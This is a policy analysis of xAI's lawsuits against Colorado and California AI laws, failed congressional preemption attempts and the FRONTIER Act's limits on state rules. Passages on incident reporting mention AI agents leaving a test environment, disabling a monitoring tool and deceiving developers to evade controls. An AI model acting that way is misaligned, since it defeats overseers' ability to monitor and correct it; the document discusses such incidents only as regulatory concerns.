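xAI has sued Colorado and California over state AI laws. The Colorado case, which is about discrimination rather than safety, is the only suit over a state AI law that the Justice Department is known to have joined. The California case is over a law on training data. By late November 2026, neither case had produced a final ruling on whether the state's law was constitutional.

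### What Colorado's 2024 act required

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about Colorado residents in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education and health care. The act targeted "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact that disfavor people because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability. Because the definition included impact, a company could break the law without intending to discriminate.

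Suppose a Denver bank used an AI tool to score mortgage applicants. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) sets out the duties that would have applied:

- The tool's developer had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. It also had to give the bank documentation about training data and bias, publish a summary of how it managed the risk, and tell the attorney general within 90 days if it learned that the tool had discriminated.
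- The bank had to run a risk-management program, assess the tool's impact and make disclosures to applicants.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of $20,000 per violation. Under an exemption that later became central to the lawsuit, the act did not count the use of AI as discrimination if it was solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

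Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed the act, and in August 2025 Attorney General Phil Weiser called it "really problematic". Legislators met in a special session that month but only postponed the act's start date to 30 June 2026.

### xAI's claims against Colorado

xAI sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026. It said the act covered Grok, its general-purpose AI model, because customers can use Grok to screen résumés, process mortgage documents and review medical images.

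xAI's broadest argument is that designing an AI model is a form of speech. Courts have treated video games and the selection of posts on social media as expression, and xAI says every choice it makes in developing Grok is expressive too. To meet Colorado's duty of care, the company would have to change Grok's training data, fine-tuning or guardrails, which it says would force it to promote the state's views on fairness.

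If every design choice were protected speech, a state would have trouble even requiring a model to refuse to help someone make nerve gas. The narrower complaint that the act covered too much is more convincing. The act covered "any content" that AI generated as a basis for an important decision. One of xAI's examples is a judge who uses AI to make a spreadsheet of job applicants' names, law schools and grades.

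xAI attacks the disclosure duties separately. The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak, even about facts, but courts are more lenient when a business has to give customers uncontroversial factual information, such as calorie counts. xAI argues that this exception applies only to advertising, and that describing a model's risk of discrimination involves contested judgments anyway, since researchers disagree about how to measure bias. It adds that Colorado could have tested the models itself and published the results.

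xAI based two more claims on the dormant Commerce Clause. The act protected Colorado residents even outside the state, so xAI, which has no office in Colorado, said it could be liable if a clinic elsewhere used Grok in treating a visiting Coloradan. xAI also argued that the burden on interstate trade far outweighed any local benefit, because existing laws already banned discrimination. The visiting-patient example is a good reason to narrow the act but a weaker one to strike all of it down, since many of the decisions it covered would have taken place in Colorado.

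Finally, xAI called the act too vague to follow. Its objection that the act did not define "reasonable care" was weak, because courts have long applied that standard in negligence cases. It had a stronger objection to the duty to report discrimination that was "reasonably likely" to have occurred, since a company could not tell from the text whether a single customer complaint would be enough.

### The Justice Department's equal protection claim

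On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case. This was its first intervention in a challenge to state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It raised only one of xAI's constitutional arguments, that the act violated the guarantee of equal protection.

The department reasoned that a company liable for unequal results would adjust its AI until different groups had roughly equal results. The company would have to take race or sex into account to do that, so in the department's view Colorado was pushing companies to discriminate. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) also objected that the state exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

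The point about pressure has some merit, because a company can't easily remove a gap between groups without looking at who belongs to each. But employers have faced similar pressure for decades under federal employment law, which allows claims over unintended disparate impact. A judge who accepted the department's theory would also cast doubt on much of that law.

The department also overstated the scope of the exemption, which it called a carveout for "discriminatory algorithms". The exemption covered only AI whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of people, such as job applicants. A tool that advertised jobs to more women would probably qualify, but one that gave women higher scores after they applied probably would not.

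The department had a procedural reason to choose this claim. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the department join on that basis the same day, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). That provision gives no such right in a case only about speech or interstate commerce, so the department would have to file its own suit or ask the court's permission to join.

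### The pause and the replacement law

Weiser did not oppose the department's motion, and the same day all three parties asked the court to pause the case. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April, mainly because doing so would save everyone the cost of litigation. His *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) gives xAI 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to request a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. Weiser may not investigate or punish any violation that occurs before the court decides that request or within 14 days afterwards.

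The order protects other companies as well as xAI. It also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

Legislators introduced one, SB 26-189, four days later. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that the new act drops the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory risk-management programs and the impact assessments.

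Much of what remains in the law requires companies to share information. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must give business customers documentation on a tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations. A bank that used a tool in turning down a mortgage applicant would have 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language. The applicant could correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible.

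Colorado was already trying to change the law when xAI sued, so the timing doesn't show that the lawsuit caused this result. A state work group's proposed replacement, which Mondaq describes, was public before the suit. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) mentions failed attempts to amend the act in 2025. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the original "was pretty aggressive".

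The suit may still have helped to break the deadlock. When xAI filed it, legislators had not introduced an amending bill that year, and their session was due to end in about a month. But the 30 June start date also put pressure on them, and it is hard to separate its effect from the suit's.

### Where the Colorado case stands

Colorado replaced the 2024 act before any court ruled on whether it was constitutional. The act never took effect, as Zweifel-Keegan noted on 20 November.

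The case remains open. As of mid-November, the docket showed no injunction request, and its latest entries, from 2 October, concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. xAI's filing deadline depends on when Weiser adopts the rules for the new act. He must do so before the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The rules were still in draft when he held a public hearing on 26 October. If he adopted them on 31 December, xAI would have until 28 January to file.

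Weiser has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust to the new act. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that such a promise would not bind Weiser. For now, the April order gives companies firmer protection because it forbids enforcement of the new act too.

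xAI will probably have to rewrite its complaint. Its equal protection claim has lost its main target, because the new act has no duty of care against algorithmic discrimination. It could adapt the disclosure claim more easily, though information that a developer gives to business customers may trouble a judge less than a statement it has to publish.

### xAI's suit over California's training data law

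xAI's California case has gone further. Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians, as Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, explain. These developers must post documentation on their websites about the data they used to train their systems. A high-level summary is enough, so they don't have to publish the data itself.

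Three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta in federal court. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argued that the law compelled it to speak, was unconstitutionally vague and took its trade secrets without compensation. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction.

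In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013. PPC Land reports that he agreed xAI could bring the case, because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he found the trade-secret claim too abstract. xAI had to show that the law would make it reveal information that was valuable because others did not know it. Bernal complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

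A company with better evidence might do better than xAI, for example by showing a judge in confidence which unusual dataset it had used and explaining how even a short summary would tip off a competitor. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction required xAI to show that it was likely to win.

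Bernal decided only that California could enforce the law while the case continued. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* therefore goes too far in describing this as the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law.

xAI took the case to the Ninth Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled yet. On 22 July a free-speech group at Columbia University filed a brief in support of the law, described in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The group argued that the public needs to know more about AI systems, and that a few large companies control most of the information about how they work. It is notable that an organization devoted to free speech took the state's side.

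The Ninth Circuit's decision will matter more to California than any ruling by the Colorado court. Federal trial judges in California have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but they can choose whether to follow the Colorado court's reasoning.

### No federal suit over SB 53 so far

The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or any other California AI law by late November 2026. When it intervened in Colorado, xAI's case over California's AB 2013 was almost four months old, and the department had not joined it. The department could not have intervened in the California case in the same way, because xAI had made no equal protection claim there.

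The department's restraint does not show that it considers SB 53 lawful. The Commerce Department was also late with its list of state laws for the task force to consider. Cooper and colleagues think the Colorado intervention could encourage challenges to other states' AI laws, and a company can bring such a challenge without waiting for the federal government.

### What this means for the November proposals

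| Claim | xAI against Colorado | Justice Department against Colorado | xAI against California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over a model's design violates free speech | Yes | No | No |
| Disclosure duties compel speech | Yes | No | Yes |
| The law is too vague | Yes | No | Yes |
| The law burdens trade or reaches beyond state borders | Yes | No | No |
| The law violates equal protection | Yes | Yes | No |
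| The law takes trade secrets without payment | No | No | Yes |

The federal government's one claim would be of little use against Newsom's proposals, because a rule that a developer must be able to shut down its model does not treat people differently by race or sex, or push the developer to do so. The claim could apply if the Legislature let a state body write "safety" standards that also covered biased hiring tools. Legislators could avoid this by limiting the standards to dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

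The compelled-speech claim is a more serious threat, but it is stronger against some required reports than others. If California required OpenAI to report that an agent had left its test environment on a certain date, OpenAI would be disclosing a plain fact. A published assessment of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe involves prediction, and xAI argues that predictive judgments fall outside the exception for factual disclosures. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish summaries of such assessments, so that requirement may be easier to challenge than Newsom's proposal for wider incident reports.

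xAI's argument about alternatives could even help California defend independent testing. The company told the Colorado court that a state could test models itself instead of making developers describe them. California wants independent organizations to do the testing, and they would need access to unreleased models, which is more intrusive than testing a public chatbot. Still, a company that had called government testing the better option would find it awkward to object to all outside testing. Trade secrets would also be safer with a tester bound to confidentiality than on a public website.

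If a court agreed that every design choice is speech, nearly all of the November plan would be at risk, including the minimum standards and the cap on recursive self-improvement. Neither court has adopted that theory so far.

The objection that a state is regulating beyond its borders is weaker against California than against Colorado. xAI's complaint lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as headquartered in California, so California would often be regulating work done within the state, although developers also train models in data centers elsewhere.

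Vagueness is the easiest problem to avoid. xAI asked what makes discrimination "reasonably likely," and similar questions could apply to a duty to report "loss of control" or a power to shut down a "dangerous" model. Listing specific events would also help answer this complaint.

Colorado also shows that a suit can suspend a law without any judgment against it. California would probably be less willing to agree to a pause, because Colorado's leaders already wanted to change their law. Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that California's justice department fought xAI's injunction request and promised to keep defending AB 2013. If a court did pause the new California rules, companies could submit delayed safety reports afterward, but the state could not use a suspended shutdown power in an emergency that occurred during the pause.

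## Three attempts in Congress to block state AI laws

Congress could override every state's AI laws with a single statute, whereas a lawsuit usually challenges one state law at a time. Some members have tried to pass such a statute three times since May 2025, but none of the attempts became law.

### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

On 22 May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) quotes a clause that would have stopped states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The bill's definition of an automated decision system included statistical software that produces a score or recommendation and materially influences a human decision, so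 an ordinary credit-scoring formula could have qualified.

The exceptions were narrow. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, lists them as pro-innovation measures, generally applicable laws and criminal provisions. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the House added the exemption for criminal penalties shortly before the vote. The criminal exemption would not have protected SB 53, which California had not yet enacted, because that law's penalties are civil. The clause would not have replaced the blocked state laws with federal safety rules.

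Republicans used a budget bill because it can pass the Senate with a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to end debate. But the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are not mainly about the budget out of such bills, so the House paired the moratorium with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems, partly with commercial AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House committee that the moratorium was "a necessary term and condition" of that spending. This argument was weak, because the department could buy new software regardless of what California required of AI developers. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called the moratorium a "giveaway to big tech" and tried unsuccessfully to remove it.

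Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban more directly to federal money. He turned it into a "temporary pause" that states would have to observe to remain eligible for additional broadband funding, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The Senate parliamentarian found that this met the Byrd Rule. The condition first applied to $500 million of new money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, said revised wording in late June still put the whole $42 billion program at risk.

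Cruz's version would have let California keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the money, a choice the House version did not give states.

The opposition crossed party lines. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and both the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she had not noticed the moratorium when she voted for the bill, MeriTalk reports. She threatened to oppose the bill when it came back from the Senate, which mattered because the House had passed it by one vote.

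Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's online safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws, but she then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against. Not all 99 senators opposed preemption, since Cruz must have voted to remove his own provision.

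### The defense bill of late 2025

Republican leaders tried again in November. On the 17th, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they were seeking support for adding a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

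Trump backed the idea the next day. "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill," he wrote, asking for one federal standard in place of 50 state regimes. But by 19 November the leaders had not released the text, so the public could not tell how long the ban would last, which laws it would exempt or whether it would come with a federal standard.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the proposal "a poison pill". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology said the proposal had nothing to do with defense and that few prominent Republicans had spoken up for it. Using a defense bill also gave Democrats more power to stop the proposal, because such a bill normally needs 60 votes to advance in the Senate and Republicans held only 53 seats.

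The text that Congress released on 7 December omitted preemption. A coalition letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), attributes this to a revolt by state legislators, attorneys general and the public. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws four days later, though a draft was already circulating in November.

### The Great American AI Act

According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. On 4 June 2026 they published the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text released for comment before a bill is formally introduced. Two more Democrats and two more Republicans supported it.

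For three years, states could not have established, kept or enforced any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including:

- choosing the objectives for training
- training or fine-tuning the model
- testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy

States could still have regulated models at or after deployment, such as how companies offer or use them. The draft also preserved generally applicable laws and common-law claims such as product liability. So a state could have required a bank to explain an AI model's role in rejecting a mortgage application, but it could not have told the developer how to train the model.

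In exchange for blocking state laws, the draft offered federal duties, much of which came from SB 53. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office describes safety frameworks, public reports on new frontier models and incident reports, with the same revenue threshold and deadlines as SB 53. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

In some ways the draft was stronger than SB 53. Large developers would have had to hire an independent verification organization to audit them every six months. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would have licensed these organizations. The auditors would have judged whether a company's safeguards were adequate as well as whether it followed its own framework. The Commerce Department could also have set a minimum quality for the frameworks. Bullock says that xAI satisfies SB 53 with a bare-bones document, which such a rule could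 have prevented.

The draft's definition of a critical safety incident also did not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The draft would therefore have been more likely than SB 53 to cover the Hugging Face attack. But unlike SB 53, it left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

Other parts of the draft were weaker than California's law. A company with $50 million or less in revenue would not have counted as a frontier developer, so a well-funded start-up with few customers could have avoided even SB 53's lighter duties. The whistleblower section protected people who reported violations of federal law, but not those who warned of a serious danger that broke no law. Bullock also found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate. The draft penalized a developer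 for failing to hire an auditor or provide records, but did not clearly require it to fix the problems the auditor found.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the federal disclosure and audit duties would have expired after three years, as would the bar on state laws. Congress could then have renewed the bar without renewing the duties.

State attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules and requested the incident reports and audits. But the federal government could have halted a state's case by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

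### The California laws at risk

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says the draft would "federalize" SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. It says the draft would preempt AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is challenging, and part of SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft's text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. In either case, California could no longer have enforced its own version. The practical difference was that federal duties would have replaced most of SB 53, while watermarking would have been left to voluntary standards. The federal reports, as Obernolte's office describes them, would not have had to summarize training data.

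Bullock expects that the draft would also have displaced some California privacy regulations on automated decisions. He cautions that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no direct precedent. He thinks courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in its 2012 ruling on California's slaughterhouse rules. California had banned the sale of certain meat, and the Court treated the ban as a command to slaughterhouses. If a state banned the sale of AI models trained without an outside audit, courts would probably treat the ban as a regulation of development, even though the sale comes later.

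### Objections to the draft

More than 100 organizations, including the unions AFSCME and SEIU, signed the letter that Demand Progress published on 18 June. They mainly objected that development and deployment could not be reliably separated. If a state forbids AI models to help people build biological weapons, they argued, a developer can comply only by training its model to refuse, so it could call the rule a regulation of development.

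This goes a little too far, because a company can also block some requests by adding a filter to a finished model. But the letter cites the companies' own safety frameworks to argue that such filters are only a thin last line of defense. It is also hard to say where development ends once a model is on sale, because developers keep fine-tuning and updating it, as the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* observes.

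The letter is more convincing about the cost of litigating whether federal law preempts a state law. An attorney general with a small budget might decide not to enforce a child-safety law against a very rich company, even if the state would eventually win.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that a state that cannot regulate AI development may struggle to prove discrimination, because only developers have the training records that can show, for example, why a hiring tool disfavors women. The group also said the draft would replace the minimum protections set by today's state laws with a federal maximum.

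State lawmakers from both parties similarly complained, in a letter of 16 June published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that the draft would override state laws without a federal framework to replace them. This is wrong about catastrophic risk, where the draft offered more auditing than California requires. But the criticism is fair on discrimination and copyright, because states would have lost the power to write rules for developers and the draft had no comparable federal rules.

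The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense. The draft would, however, have required employers to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, doubted that the government would have enough staff to enforce the safety rules. The draft authorized more than six times CAISI's current $15 million a year, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

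House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft within hours. Its three co-chairs said in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Obernolte and Trahan had incorporated two bills by one of the co-chairs, Ted Lieu, into the draft. The statement did not name any provision that the co-chairs wanted to change.

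The draft had opponents on the right as well. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", and the industry group NetChoice said the audits could endanger trade secrets. The White House wanted preemption but was skeptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan had offered regulation in exchange for preemption, but many of the people whose support they needed disliked one or the other.

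Bullock's assessment is the most useful because he wanted a federal law and still opposed this one. He considered it the best federal plan for frontier AI so far, but thought its preemption was so broad that it made the plan harmful overall. He would have accepted a version that preempted state laws only where it put federal rules in their place. In July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

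### How the proposals changed

| | Budget bill, 2025 | Defense bill, 2025 | Great American AI Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the bar | Ten years, or five in the abandoned compromise | No wording released by 19 November | Three years |
| State laws affected | Most laws specific to AI | State AI laws, with no details released | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models |
| Federal duties in return | None | None announced | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits |
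| Support | Republicans | Republican leaders and Trump | Three Republicans and three Democrats |
| Outcome | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Left out of the final text | Never advanced beyond a draft; a narrower bill followed |

### The June draft and the November proposals

If Congress had enacted the June draft at the end of 2026, the bar would have lasted until the end of 2029. Until then, the Legislature could not have passed an enforceable law on AI development, which is the subject of most of Newsom's plan.

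Under the draft, as under the White House's March framework, California probably could not have capped recursive self-improvement. This would have been the clearest loss, because the draft included no federal cap.

California would also have lost the power to require independent testing before release, because the definition of development explicitly included it. The federal audits would have partly made up for this, but an auditor who reports every six months could more easily miss a test that goes wrong over a weekend than the embedded evaluators in California's plan could. The state could probably still have required tests of models already on the market.

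Whether a minimum safety standard survived would have depended on how a developer could meet it. California could perhaps have required companies to monitor customers' accounts for signs of hacking, since that monitoring happens after a model is released. A standard that a company could meet only by retraining its model would probably have failed under Bullock's reading.

Wider incident-reporting rules would also have fared differently for released models and models in development. A duty to report break-ins by a released model would have had a good chance of surviving. But the Hugging Face attack involved experimental models in an internal test, so OpenAI could have argued that a duty to report it regulated development. California's attorney general might still have learned of such an attack by opting to receive the federal reports.

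The shutdown power would have been most likely to survive for models already in customers' hands. For a model running only inside a company, its survival would have depended on whether internal use counts as deployment. California could have argued that it does, because the draft itself required safety frameworks to cover "internal" deployment decisions. That argument might have worked for a model that employees used every day, but it would have been much weaker for one still in training or testing. The draft gave no federal official an emergency shutdown power to replace the state's.

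## The FRONTIER Act and its limits on state rules

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of their June draft. The draft would have kept states from regulating any part of AI development, while the bill would restrict states only on what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, who audits developers, and which incidents developers have to report. The sponsors narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of feedback, according to a statement from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases.

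Much of Newsom's plan falls outside those subjects. But the parts inside them are the ones that would tell California what companies are doing.

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by computing power, revenue and spending on AI. The revenue and spending thresholds apply to totals for the previous three years, including those of affiliates.

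| Tier | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government; report on risks from internal use |
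| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organization for continuous assessment |

A company has to pass both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A start-up that spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier. California's Government Operations Agency, by contrast, wants heavy spending alone to be enough.

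A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would run most of the system. This official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks; SB 53 sets no such minimum. The official could raise the thresholds for each tier but not lower them.

Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours would start once a company knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. Loss of control and unauthorized access to model weights would both count, even if nobody got hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within three days of learning about it. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that a smaller case, such as an agent disabling a monitoring tool, does not count.

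Companies that break these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company that reported an incident ten days late could owe up to $10 million. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue over violations, but a federal suit over the same violations would put theirs on hold.

The bill does not protect whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this omission and to the preemption in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that any member of the public could send the Under Secretary an incident report, but that an employee who did so could lose their job.

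### The licensed verifiers

The yearly auditor would check whether a large developer followed its own framework. For a very large developer, a licensed verification organization would also judge whether the framework was good enough. A company would pass if its safeguards ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a model expected to bring enormous medical advances could pass despite a substantial chance of catastrophe. A state minimum standard could instead limit the risk regardless of the benefits.

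Each company would choose its own federally licensed verifier. The verifier would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months and recommend corrections. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether it was adequate.

The bill doesn't clearly require the company to make the corrections, a weakness Bullock also saw in the June draft. The Under Secretary might be able to add that duty, because the licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". A verifier that found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

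### Federal emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. This power is broader than the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests, because the bill defines the phrase as a present or impending risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, even if the harm itself isn't about to happen.

An emergency would proceed roughly like this:

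1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if there isn't time.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
3. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, based on a written finding. That order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
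4. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional objections. A company that defied an order could owe $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

This is a much better tool than the export law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. It could stop a training run or agents working inside a company, and the company would learn the reasons. The public might not learn them, at least at first, because the Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. The Secretary would also have to send Congress a copy of every order within three days.

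The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to get around this by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

### What the preemption clause covers

Section 9(b) forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in any of the three subject areas:

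- disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including its test results and its models' relevant abilities
- outside audits, tests or certification related to catastrophic risk, including any duty to give an auditor access to a model
- reports to a government about safety or security incidents

These areas cover more than the federal duties that would replace state law. The bill regulates only companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations, but the clause protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. If a smaller model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, California could not require the developer to disclose that risk, and the bill would not require it either.

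The clause on incident reports goes furthest because it isn't limited to catastrophic risk. If California wanted AI companies to report every suicide linked to a chatbot, it could require reports about minors, because the clause exempts laws that protect them. It probably could not require reports about adults, even though federal law would not require them either. A court might narrow the clause because its heading refers to "frontier AI", but the text below the heading covers any AI model.

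Section 9 has no separate start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers, however, would have a year to publish their frameworks and complete the first audit, and very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one. Until those requirements take effect, states could be unable to fill the gap.

The limits on states have no expiry date, unlike the three-year bar in the June draft. They would also remain if the Under Secretary raised the thresholds so that federal duties covered fewer companies. *Congress moves at tech pace* raises the worry that the bill would displace state laws even though its own rules might not survive review. The bill has no provision that would restore the state laws if a court struck down the federal rules.

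### What "new" means

The bill does not define "new" or give a cut-off date, so it is unclear whether SB 53 would survive.

If courts read "new obligation" in the everyday sense of a recent one, the clause would block only state duties created after the bill became law, and California could keep enforcing SB 53. The state would then have a reason to pass further rules before Congress acted. If Becerra signed an independent-testing law in a special session and Congress passed the FRONTIER Act a month later, the clause would not block the testing law.

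But "new" could also mean additional to what federal law requires. California could then enforce duties that matched the federal ones but nothing stricter, much as under the ceilings that ban state requirements "in addition to, or different than" federal ones. Only part of SB 53 would remain enforceable. For example, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $900 million on AI over three years would count as large in California but not under the bill. Its duty to publish a safety framework would exist only in state law, so that duty would be "new".

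The sponsors seem more likely to have intended the second meaning. A section-by-section summary of the bill on Trahan's website describes the clause as "aimed at" state laws such as SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, and a clause limited to future laws would not cover SB 53. The ban on *enforcing* state requirements also supports this reading, because it would add little if the clause covered only laws that states could no longer adopt. But a judge has to interpret the words Congress passes, and might give the summary little weight. Congress could settle the question by adding a date or naming the laws it wants to displace.

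The dispute matters less for the November proposals because, if the Legislature passed them after the FRONTIER Act, they would be recent laws, and most would also go beyond federal law.

### The November proposals under Section 9(b)

The clause clearly covers **independent testing**, so California could not require outside testing for catastrophic risk at any stage or make companies accept embedded evaluators. The bill is stricter here than the June draft, which would probably have let states require tests of models already on the market. California might try using state employees as testers, since the clause covers assessment by a "person" other than the developer, and federal statutes usually don't treat a government as a person. But the bill elsewhere refers to "any State, member of the public, or other person", which suggests that a state counts as one.

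The two auditing laws Newsom signed in September have a better chance of surviving the FRONTIER Act. They regulate auditors and do not require developers to hire one, so they impose little or nothing on developers.

The clause also covers broader incident reporting, but California would lose less there. The federal definition already includes loss of control, and the federal deadline is shorter than the current state one. The attorney general could opt in to receive the reports, but the state could no longer add reportable events of its own, such as any interference with monitoring.

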